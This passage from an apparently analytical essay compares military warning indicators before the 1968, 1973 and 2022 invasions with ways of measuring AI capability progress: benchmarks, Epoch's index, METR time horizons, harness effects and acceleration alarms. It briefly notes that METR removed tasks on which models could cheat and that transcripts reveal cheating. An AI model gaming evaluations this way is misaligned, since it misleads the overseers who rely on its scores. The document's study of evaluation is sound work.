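The build-up was huge compared with the usual positions of these forces, and it was never reversed. Mid-August nevertheless looked calmer than the week before. The Soviet and Czechoslovak governments had reached a tenuous agreement at the start of the month, and when no invasion followed, US assessments placed less emphasis on the Soviet ability to invade. Grabo points out that this ability was still growing. Soviet supply preparations continued until at least 10 August, and senior officers were still inspecting the troops after that.

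Analysts disagreed before most of the troops moved. A study that Grabo quotes in the second volume of the *Handbook* describes two groups in mid-July. One thought the Soviet Union had matured since 1956 and would not damage its relations with the West by invading, so it was inclined to read each later troop movement as more pressure on Dubček. The other thought the Soviet leaders could not accept the loss of Czechoslovakia and would use force if they had to. Both groups saw the same movements, and a fixed military baseline could show that the forces had grown but not whether they were there to invade or to apply pressure.

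Grabo also blames a fear of being wrong. After the invasion, she asked a senior intelligence officer why nobody had been willing to call it probable, and he gave that reason. Analysts expected clearer evidence if an attack became imminent, but that evidence did not come. The US government may also have had little use for a firm warning, since a NATO alert could have made matters worse. Grabo thinks this added to the reluctance.

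Historians disagree about how clear the warnings were. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* cites declassified papers in which the agency said on 2 August that an invasion could come two weeks later. On 20 August the CIA linked an emergency meeting of Soviet leaders to a likely invasion, but President Lyndon Johnson rejected that reading. Brand, in *Intelligence, warning, and policy*, argues that the warnings were neither forceful nor convincing enough to change anyone's mind. Her notes quote a White House memo of 25 July whose writer was inclined to think the activity was an exercise. The two accounts are compatible, because a warning that the Soviet Union could invade is much weaker than a warning that it probably would.

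Grabo was on the losing side of this argument, so her account may favour the second group. But she also records an error in the opposite direction. The invasion shifted the standard for alarm among many of the people it had most surprised, and they began to worry that the Soviet Union would invade Romania next, although there was almost no sign of a build-up on the Romanian border.

### Egypt and Israel, 1973

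In 1973 the Egyptian army repeatedly exercised near the Suez Canal, which separated it from Israeli forces in Sinai. It called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year. In the spring, Israel responded to one apparent threat by raising its alert and mobilising some forces, at a cost that accounts put at $10 million or more. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had said that war was unlikely, and he became more credible when no attack came that spring or summer.

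Egypt began another exercise on 1 October. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two reports that week listing features that did not fit an exercise and suggesting that the exercise was a cover for war. His superior did not pass them on. On 4 October, air photographs showed more Egyptian forces along the canal than Israel had ever seen there. That day Egypt also announced it was releasing some reservists. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

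The forces on 4 October were exceptional compared with all previous deployments, although the reservists and the traffic were familiar from earlier exercises. Zeira and his senior analysts still thought war improbable, partly because they assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack alone. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". It was based on good intelligence about Egyptian thinking, but President Anwar Sadat had given up waiting for those weapons in late 1972.

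Israel was therefore misled by both a shifting baseline and a fixed one. The repeated exercises had raised the level of activity that seemed normal, and Israel kept relying on a fixed condition for war after it had stopped being true. Grabo lists 1973 among five crises in which there was no lack of indications, but too many people could not or would not believe them. The fixed condition made disbelief seem reasonable because it appeared to rule out war even as new signs of it arrived.

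It is unclear whether the spring alert was a false alarm. Sadat later claimed he had staged the scare as a deception, while some historians think he really planned to attack in May and postponed it. In either case, Israeli leaders learned that they could ignore a build-up without harm. They had good reason not to mobilise every time, since twenty responses at $10 million each would have cost $200 million and repeatedly taken thousands of people from their jobs.

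### Ukraine, 2021–22

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021 and then withdrew many of them. In September it held a large exercise, Zapad-21, partly in Belarus. According to Abdalla, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, British officials became more worried towards the end of the year because important units from the exercise had not gone home and had large stocks of ammunition with them. Satellite images showed that the support units needed for an invasion were arriving, and US officials noticed that medical supplies were being distributed.

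Analysts also compared the build-up with earlier ones. In April, the US secretary of state had called it the largest on Ukraine's borders since 2014. The following winter, Estonia's foreign intelligence service counted more than 150,000 troops in the largest Russian build-up in 30 years, and judged that they would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

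Analysts can test whether a build-up is only an exercise by checking whether the troops leave when it is due to end. Units that stay behind suggest it was something more, even if everyone has become used to exercises. This test would have come too late in 1973, because Egypt attacked before its exercise was due to finish. Support units can also help analysts distinguish a threat from preparation for fighting. Tanks on a border may be there to frighten a neighbour, but field hospitals add little to a threat, and an army needs them if it expects casualties.

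The French military accepted that Russia was building up its forces but doubted that it would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought that Russia had other options. They may have been right about the cost, but it did not deter President Vladimir Putin. The first group of US analysts had made a similar mistake in 1968.

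An intelligence adviser close to President Volodymyr Zelensky believed until the day of the invasion that Putin was bluffing. Ukrainian officials had focused on one indicator, orders for tactical preparations that they thought any successful invasion would require, and they never saw those orders. Abdalla and colleagues note that Russia could attack without the preparations Ukraine considered essential. The Ukrainian government also wanted to avoid a panic, so its public statements are a poor guide to what all its officials believed, and its armed forces did prepare.

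A single missing indicator can outweigh much other evidence. Suppose the build-up makes an attack four times as likely as a bluff. If analysts believe that the orders would appear before 95% of attacks and never before a bluff, their absence cuts the odds of an attack from 4 to 0.2 (4 × 0.05), and the probability from 80% to 17%. If the orders would in fact appear before only half of attacks, the odds fall to 2 and the probability to 67%. The estimate depends heavily on a figure that nobody can measure well, since wars are rare and armies differ.

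Abdalla and colleagues treat the case as a resounding success for warning. The governments that believed the warnings used the time to arm and train Ukrainian forces and to coordinate with allies. But indicators may not explain all of this success, because the United States and Britain also had secret intelligence. In January, for example, the US government published claims that Russia was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the country. Abdalla and colleagues also wrote less than three months after the invasion, when the classified record was still closed.

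### Adversaries who know what analysts are watching

An adversary can change its behaviour in response to an indicator list, whereas a coral reef doesn't react to the alert levels scientists set for it. The adversary doesn't need to steal the list, because any competent general staff can work out most of what is on it.

An adversary can act without triggering the indicators. In 1962 the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile units without any rumour of the movement reaching the West. US intelligence noticed only when ships carried them to Cuba. In August 1961, East Germany closed the border inside Berlin almost in front of Western patrols. Grabo says the available evidence had pointed instead to the closing of the border between Berlin and the surrounding country. Indicator lists are least useful against small operations that need few unusual preparations.

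An adversary can also raise the baseline, as Egypt did. If it sends 40,000 troops to the border every month, analysts come to see their arrival as routine. An alarm with a moving baseline will then stay silent, while one with a fixed baseline will sound every month until people ignore it, as hospital staff do with monitor alarms.

Counting the units that stay at the front is a better defence. Suppose three battalions drive to the front every morning and two drive back every evening. Each day looks like the last, and the traffic in both directions suggests routine training, but after 20 days there are 20 extra battalions at the front. A running total of arrivals minus departures reveals the buildup, provided that observers can tell how many units have left.

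Deceivers also supply explanations, as when the Soviet Union announced several exercises in the summer of 1968. Grabo says none of them was genuine. The announcements partly worked, even though Western services had long expected an exercise to serve as cover for an attack. She cites the historian Barton Whaley's study of surprise attacks, which found that deception almost always succeeded, however experienced the victim was. As a partial defence, she advises being especially suspicious when a government's language becomes friendlier while its forces keep growing.

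Real preparations include steps that armies rarely take in peacetime, such as requisitioning trucks, stockpiling blood and keeping reservists from their jobs. An adversary could take these steps to create a convincing false alarm, but repeating them every month would be expensive, so these indicators are harder to inflate than troop numbers. Publishing the evidence carries risks. The US and British governments released intelligence in early 2022 to discredit Russian denials before Russia could make them, and Abdalla and colleagues warn that such releases can endanger sources. The releases can also show the adversary what to hide next time.

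Even without deception, repeated warnings can lose credibility. In the first week of October 1969, US analysts began to forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in Laos. After eight weekly repetitions they dropped the forecast, although they still believed it, because readers had begun to question it and it was losing its effect. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February. Grabo recommends forecasting whether an attack is probable and saying little about when, because attackers often postpone. This avoids some wrong predictions, but commanders deciding whether to keep troops on alert need some idea of the date.

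### What evaluations have found

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of analysts working with and without indicator lists. The nearest evidence concerns structured analytic techniques, a wider family of set procedures that includes indicator lists and is meant to keep analysts from jumping to conclusions. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a RAND report, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that US agencies did not systematically check whether the techniques worked. In a small sample of intelligence reports they reviewed, those using the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes, but the review did not show that their conclusions were more accurate.

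Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) explain in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* how such techniques could do harm. Most biases have an opposite, so a procedure that makes people less overconfident may leave them underconfident. The techniques also divide one judgement into many smaller ones, and people who rate the same evidence inconsistently can add error at each step. Both problems could affect indicator lists. A list may lead analysts to overreact after a missed attack, and it requires them to decide whether dozens of vague items apply.

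In a later experiment, *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested one of the best-known techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts rate each piece of evidence against every explanation. Fifty intelligence analysts worked on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Those who had trained in the technique and used it were slightly less accurate than those who used no set method. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across people, cut the average error by 61%. The experiment shows that a procedure can look rigorous without improving judgement, but it is weak evidence about a chronology kept for months, because the task was artificial and took far less time than a real crisis.

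Real warnings are difficult to score because a successful one may prevent the event it predicted. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence*, her 1987 guide for students, that "a non-event attracts no attention". Suppose analysts watch 100 build-ups, 10 of which would lead to an attack. They warn about nine of the 10 and about 30 of the 90 harmless ones. If governments use the warnings to prevent four attacks, the record will show five correct warnings, 34 apparent false alarms and one miss, making the analysts look less accurate than if everybody had ignored them.

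Studying famous attacks creates a different error. A historian who examined only the attacks in this example would find that warnings preceded most of them, but would miss the 30 harmless build-ups that looked just as threatening. Czechoslovakia, Egypt and Ukraine are famous cases because an attack followed. A good list should also distinguish real attacks from episodes that ended without an invasion at the time, such as Israel's alert in the spring of 1973, the fears for Romania and the Russian build-up of April 2021. The list could easily rule out Romania, where there was no build-up. The other two are harder because both involved real military activity and may have been rehearsals or postponed attacks.

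Analysts can avoid choosing cases after the fact if they record every forecast with a probability before the outcome is known. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at separating events that happened from those that didn't, but underconfident, giving probabilities that were not extreme enough. This fits Grabo's complaint that professionals word their warnings too cautiously, although most of the forecasts did not concern surprise attacks. Scoring still can't show what would have happened if a government had ignored a warning.

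## What can serve as a fixed reference point for AI capability?

Intelligence analysts can compare a troop build-up with one from ten years earlier because they count the same things each time, such as tanks and battalions. AI capability has no unit like that. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers or automatic marking. A benchmark can stay the same for years, as a fixed baseline should, but it covers only a narrow range of ability.

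FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how quickly models can pass through that range. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably explain little of the rise, but they mean the first and last scores are not directly comparable.

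Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the life of a benchmark with one formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

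Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 5, and the best model's capability rises by 0.55 a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for leading models.

| | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.7% |
| After 1 year | 2.55 | 9.5% |
| After 2 years | 3.10 | 62% |
| After 3 years | 3.65 | 96% |
| After 4 years | 4.20 | 99.8% |

Capability grows equally fast throughout, but the score gains 53 points in the second year and less than 4 in the fourth. Someone who followed only this benchmark would think progress had suddenly accelerated and then stopped.

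### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A harder benchmark can replace a saturated one if some models have taken both, much as a weather station can replace a thermometer after running the old and new ones side by side. Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduced the scores. Two models can be compared without taking the same test if a chain of overlapping tests connects them. Epoch uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known capability index.

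The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because those depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark that tests common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else relative to it.

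On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. Its predicted score on WinoGrande is

1 / (1 + e⁻²·⁶⁵) = 0.93

or 93%. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and a predicted score of 83%. WinoGrande barely separates the two. A benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4 would give GPT-5 65% and GPT-4 3%, so harder benchmarks do most of the work of telling recent models apart.

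The published index uses the same method with larger numbers, which put GPT-5 at 150. Pinning one benchmark doesn't fix the scores of old models, which can change when Epoch adds models or benchmarks and fits the formula again. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.3, and a later Epoch table lists it at 142.7. Epoch estimates that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, so this 0.4-point difference equals about ten days of progress. That is harmless, but a bigger change in the mix of benchmarks could change old scores more.

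Other organisations keep their own versions. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's in-house figure as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a version, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The periods differ and the benchmarks may too, so the gap between 14 and 16.4 is not evidence that OpenAI's models are improving faster than everyone else's.

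A new version of an index can make its scores impossible to compare with earlier ones. When the testing company Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index to version 4.3 in September 2026, two models led with 53. By late November the index was at version 5.0.1, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported several leading models at 62. Because both the models and the index had changed, nobody can tell how much of the nine-point difference is progress without scoring the same models on both versions.

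A single number also hides differences between models. On a programming benchmark, Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted and some of Google's Gemini models did worse, while the pattern reversed on a benchmark with images. The index also misses whatever its benchmarks leave out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

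### Human time as the yardstick

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses the time skilled people take to complete tasks as a reference point. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, using 170 tasks that mostly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

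To time a task, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model then attempts each task six times, and that METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation above, the curve is

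P(success) = σ(slope × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. Suppose h is 60 minutes and the slope is 0.6. The model should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

This is the formula behind the capability index, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. A task that took a programmer two hours in 2024 is still rated at two hours when new models appear.

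Measuring models against humans also let METR extend its record backwards. Kwa and colleagues added a set of very short tasks so that they could measure models from before 2023, and the resulting series begins in 2019. They could do this only because the old models could still be run. McClenachan similarly measured fish in old photographs.

The horizon is easy to misread. Task times are set by people with no background in the project, so a task that takes a new hire two hours might take someone who knows the project much less. A model can also fail at tasks below its horizon and succeed at tasks above it. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

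Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps for a model either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian re-analysed results for 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

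Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that nobody has a scale for AI on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. If he is right, neither yardstick can show whether this year's progress was larger than last year's, though both can still show that a model does things its predecessors couldn't.

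### Running out of hard tasks

Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If it completes nearly every task, the data fit a horizon just above the longest task about as well as one many times longer. METR's current set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that only five of those 31 have measured human times and that the rest rely on estimates. The comparison with human performance on the longest tasks therefore depends mostly on judgement.

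The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. A different set of tasks, for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra came so close to completing the set that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

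Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to make. Timing two people on each of 30 forty-hour tasks requires 2,400 hours, even if everyone finishes. Models may saturate the new tasks before the timing is complete.

METR released new results in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

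Open-ended tasks raise the highest level of capability a test can measure, but they again rely on a human judge, whose standards can shift. The students in Levari's study widened their idea of an unethical proposal as such proposals became rarer, and a researcher who sees hundreds of AI-designed evaluations might come to expect more or less of them. If METR kept the 2026 designs and mixed some of them, unlabelled, with those from 2028, a change in the marks for the old designs would reveal a shift in the judge's standards.

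Real work makes a poor fixed baseline for AI capability, because the tasks people give to models can change as the models improve. Some critics would still rather measure AI on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark, and extrapolations of it from index scores, greatly exaggerate the length of research task that models can do inside companies such as OpenAI. He has a point about the length, because METR's tasks are neater than most jobs. But success rates on real work are hard to compare over time. The iXBT report says that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the success rate will understate the progress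 and could even stay level while the models get better.

### When the test itself changes

Revising a set of tasks can change earlier estimates, even when the revision is justified. In January 2026, METR moved from its first set of tasks to the current one, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could cheat. The revision also shifted the estimates for models that had not changed.

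| | 50% horizon, first version | 50% horizon, revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4 under the first version, and 59 times as long under the revised version. This widened the gap between the two models from four doublings to almost six, and the revision also raised METR's estimate of the recent growth rate. The new values generally lie within the old confidence intervals, so the revision doesn't prove that the first version was wrong. However, an old figure for one model should not be compared with a new figure for another. METR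 changed the numbers again in March 2026, after it found a mistake in its statistical method.

The revision came with a change of harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it through a task. METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the first set of tasks in both systems. With the move to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Much of this may be noise, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Because it had run the same models in both systems, METR could conclude that the new harness caused only a small part of the overall change.

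Harnesses can matter far more than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the foundation scored it at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. A reader who saw the lower score first and the higher one a month later could easily mistake the difference for a month of progress.

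The standard harness keeps the comparison fair, but it can hide what a new model can do with tools that suit it. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, so its record reflects both the models and the software of their time. Separating the two effects requires running a new model in the old harness and an old model in the new one. The second test is impossible once the old model is no longer available.

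### What an archive would have to keep

A model's name is not enough to identify what an evaluator tested, as the two versions of GPT-4 in METR's table show. An archive needs a record of the exact dated version, its settings and the company's hidden instructions, as well as a runnable copy of the model itself. Anyone can still run GPT-2 because OpenAI published its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Most leading models since then have been available only through their developers' servers, and access can end at short notice. In March 2023 OpenAI gave researchers only days of warning before withdrawing Codex, a programming model that many published studies had used. After protests, it let researchers apply for continued access.

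Anthropic has made the clearest promise, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents the worst loss, since nobody can recreate deleted weights exactly. It does not oblige Anthropic to let outsiders run a retired model, and it would not bind anyone after the company closed. Stored weights also need working software. To run on METR's revised tasks, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the way they used tools.

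METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in that revision, because some were no longer available and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. It had to reuse the old estimates for the pre-2023 part of its long-run trend. METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them. Without that run, the first row of the table above would have had no revised figure, and nobody could have added one later.

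An old model that still runs can serve as the reference point. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a single-task pilot, reported in a research note rather than a full study. But it compares two models directly, without needing a scale, and researchers could repeat it with each new model as long as they can still use Opus 4.6.

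The tasks have to stay private as well as unchanged. If they leak into training data, later models may memorize the answers, and scores will rise without any gain in ability. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests open models on them only through providers that store no data. Privacy makes the results harder for outsiders to check, so an archive would need a custodian whom both developers and critics trust. The archive would also have to keep tasks with known faults, because an old score can be interpreted only with the test that produced it.

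Raw outputs can keep part of a record usable after access to a model has ended. If an evaluator finds an error in an answer key, it can regrade the stored answers. METR publishes data for both versions of its tasks and the code for its analysis. By its count, about 115 of the original 170 tasks kept the same definition after the revision. Researchers could therefore compare a withdrawn model's old results with a new model's results on only those tasks, though they would still have to allow for the change of harness. Complete transcripts would be more useful than scores because they also show whether a model solved a task or cheated.

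Human results need the same care. METR's times come from successful attempts, but an attempt abandoned after ten hours is also evidence that a task is long, and later analysts can use it only if the record is kept. The archive should also note which tools people had. A programmer who works with an AI assistant in 2028 will finish sooner than one who worked alone in 2024, and may have become slower at working without it. If METR timed new tasks with such people without recording the difference, its human baseline would shift too.

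Even a complete archive of public models would miss part of the frontier. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 covered four unreleased models, three that had finished training between July and October and one from 2022. Outsiders can't add such models to a public record unless the developer lets someone test them.

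## How soon could an acceleration in AI progress be detected?

An archive of models and tasks can show that a new model does things an old one couldn't. Showing that progress has sped up takes more data, because it requires comparing two rates, and just after a change the newer rate is estimated from only a few models. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies Epoch's capability index, tested how long detection would take. Nobody knows the true pace of AI progress, so they used simulated data with a known pace.

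### A simulated doubling

In their main example, the researchers generated about 600 imaginary models with release dates scattered between 2020 and 2030. The models' capabilities followed a straight line that became twice as steep at the start of 2027, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The 30 imaginary benchmarks got harder at the old rate throughout. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.

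They then estimated each model's capability from its scores alone, as they do for real models. Next they fitted a line with a single bend to the frontier models, those that beat every earlier one, using software to choose the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. In this example, that happened about three months after the pace doubled.

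Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half to four times its basic level made detection 4.1 times slower on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling. This may be because much faster models soon score above 95% on most benchmarks, and the simulation discards those scores.

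When Ho and colleagues ran the same test on data without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Short stretches of data make such errors more likely. For example, four frontier models released a month apart, with a noise of 0.05, give a slope with a standard error of about 0.27 a year, half the actual rate of 0.55. The slope would therefore have to be off by two standard errors to appear to double. That is rare in any one stretch, but much more likely somewhere in a long record when the software can choose where to put the bend.

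Suppose a regulator uses this test as a trigger, with a 10% chance of a real doubling in each period examined, and the test catches 90% of real doublings. Over 1,000 periods, it would give 90 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so only 21% of alarms would be real. That share would be 42% with a false-positive rate of 14%, and 16% with a rate of 54%. A regulator could accept this many false alarms if an alarm led only to a request for more data. If each alarm halted training, companies would have good grounds to dispute it, and people might ignore later alarms after a few false ones.

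The 38% is also a share of simulated records, so it doesn't give the average time between false alarms. If a regulator ran the test every quarter and each run had an independent 38% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 85%. The true figure would be lower because the runs would share most of their data, but the simulation doesn't show by how much. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it only to prompt further investigation. They suggest that sequential testing, the branch of statistics that includes CUSUM, could improve it.

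On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. The new slope was 1.95 times as steep, so a trigger set at a doubling would not have fired. The bend came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it is hard to attribute the bend to them. Ho and colleagues ran this test more than a year after the bend, so it can't confirm the three-month delay.

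In practice, researchers took much longer to recognise the change. In March 2025, 11 months after the bend, the first version of Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". According to the post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this was based on six data points. METR's revised estimates provided firmer support in January 2026, 21 months after the bend. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, found a break in its own trend at December 2025 and was published ten months after that break. None of these researchers was running a continuous alarm, so a dedicated monitor could be faster.

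### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a limit on the pace of progress that every AI company could use. The first step is to measure progress, for which they prefer Epoch's capability index. The second is to calculate a baseline rate, r₀, from a fixed period. The third is to compare a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one:

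r = (newer score − older score) / time between releases

A company crosses the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart. If it releases models more often than that, the comparison uses an older model.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's safety framework. At five times the normal pace, three months bring 15 months' worth of progress, which is a year more than usual. Anthropic's policy uses a doubled pace, which takes a year to produce the same gain.

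Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They read the scores off a graph in Anthropic's report on the model, so the figures are approximate. Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, a rise of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

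The result depends heavily on which older model is used. Opus 4.5 was below the trend, at only seven points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released nine months earlier. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, Anthropic's pace up to Mythos was 20.6 points a year, or 1.3 times the baseline. Measured from Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before Mythos, the pace was 3.3 times the baseline.

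The rule also misses lasting accelerations below its threshold, so a company could progress at four times the normal pace for years without triggering it. A cumulative alarm would catch this by adding up progress above the baseline and sounding when the total reached one year's normal progress. At five times the baseline pace, it would sound after three months, as the proposed rule does. It would also sound after four months at four times the pace and after 12 months at twice the pace. Counting from Opus 4.5, the total would have been about seven months of normal progress when Mythos came out.

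Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold lags behind events. A model's score reflects research that people and older models did before the model existed, so by the time a model crosses the threshold, it may already be speeding up work on its successor. They see this lag as a reason why companies should be willing to accept the threshold as a minimum, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants early warning.

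### Which years count as the trend

In January 2026, METR published three estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, each starting from a different year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Speed of an 89-day doubling relative to this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | The same |

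An alarm set at twice the baseline pace would go off with the first baseline but not with the other two, although all three are compared with the same recent models. Even the first comparison understates the change, because the period since 2019 includes the fast years after 2024.

The estimates are also uncertain. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and none for the doubling time since 2024. Its older set of tasks gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for these periods, so much of the apparent speed-up came from new tasks. An alarm that compared the new rate with an old one would have counted this revision as faster progress. New models have changed the estimates less. A dashboard by Poleg, with METR results up to April 2026, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

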